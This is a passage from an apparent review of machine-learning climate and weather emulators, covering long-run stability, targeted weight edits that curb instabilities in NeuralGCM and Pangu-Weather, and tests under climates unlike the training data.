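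Ainslie and colleagues also applied the formula to the finest waves alone, and it again predicted the error after ten steps. They conclude that spectral bias enters through new one-step errors rather than through stronger amplification of small scales. But ten steps cover only 0.01 units of time, while GraphCast's excess small-scale energy took weeks to appear. The experiment cannot show whether amplification causes that slower growth.

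### Emulators that run for decades

Long stable runs are now common among climate emulators, which usually have coarser grids than weather models and sometimes take longer time steps. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether these differences explain the stability by training small versions of Aurora with fine and coarse grids and with steps of 6 and 24 hours. All four versions ran for four simulated years without blowing up. The version with the coarse grid and 24-hour steps had the most accurate seasonal cycle, so coarser grids and longer steps seem to improve the simulated climate more than the stability.

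DLESyM and the Fourier network ACE2 have both run for 1,000 simulated years. *SamudrACE* (2025) couples an atmosphere network of the ACE family to a convolutional ocean network, and reports stable simulations lasting centuries with realistic El Niño variability. A short training record can also be enough for stability. According to *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026), the emulator LUCIE can train on as little as two years of data.

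Another way to avoid runaway errors is to remove the atmosphere's own feedback loop. *FASST* (Aggarwal, Watson-Parris and Chapman, 2026) uses a convolutional network that calculates the atmosphere's effect on the surface from the current ocean and ice, without carrying any atmospheric state forward. Errors can feed back only through the physical ocean model and a second network for sea ice. The coupled system ran for 140 years with an average sea-surface temperature within 0.05 K of the reference model's, but its El Niño variations were too weak, at 0.62 K compared with 1.02 K.

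NeuralGCM instead combines physical equations for large-scale air flow with fully connected networks for smaller-scale processes. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues ran a coarse version for 40 years with prescribed sea temperatures, and the runs from 22 of 37 starting conditions were stable. A later version that also predicts rainfall was more stable. In *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024), runs from all 37 starting conditions lasted the full 20 years, and 731 of 732 further runs lasted 22 years.

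Pantiukhin and colleagues traced the breakdown of another NeuralGCM version to winds in the upper atmosphere. Its network amplified disturbances there until the model failed after about four months. Halving six columns of weights that control those winds kept the disturbances below the instability threshold for a year. With each of three random changes of the same size to the same weights, the model failed within 110 days. This is direct evidence that the learned part of the model caused the instability.

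All six edited runs kept their monthly global averages within broad physical limits for 20 years when the correction also held the average surface pressure fixed, while none of the unedited runs did so for more than four years. But one edited run developed a persistently cold polar vortex, and after ten years its lower stratosphere was about 11 K too cold.

An edit can lower an error without repairing its cause. Pantiukhin and colleagues also changed 6,144 weights in Pangu-Weather's output layer, which reduced its average cold bias after 60 days from 2.09 to 0.78 K. But in ten-day tests, warming the forecast by the same small amount after every step worked at least as well.

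In a coupled emulator, an error in air temperature can come from the ocean network. The default configuration of DLESyM version 1.0 was 5.8 to 7.1 K too warm near the surface in the Arctic. Replacing its ocean network with another from the same release removed most of the excess in a one-year test, while replacing only the atmosphere network had little effect.

The hardest test for a climate emulator is a climate unlike the one in its training data. NeuralGCM responded plausibly when Kochkov and colleagues raised sea temperatures by 1 or 2 K, but not when they raised them by 4 K, and its climate drifted in these experiments. Pantiukhin and colleagues cite a comparison of several emulators in which some simulated cooler land when the seas were uniformly warmer. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tests an ocean emulator on conditions from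 about 6,000 years ago, when the seasonal pattern of sunlight was different, and finds that it reproduces regional features of the upper ocean's response.
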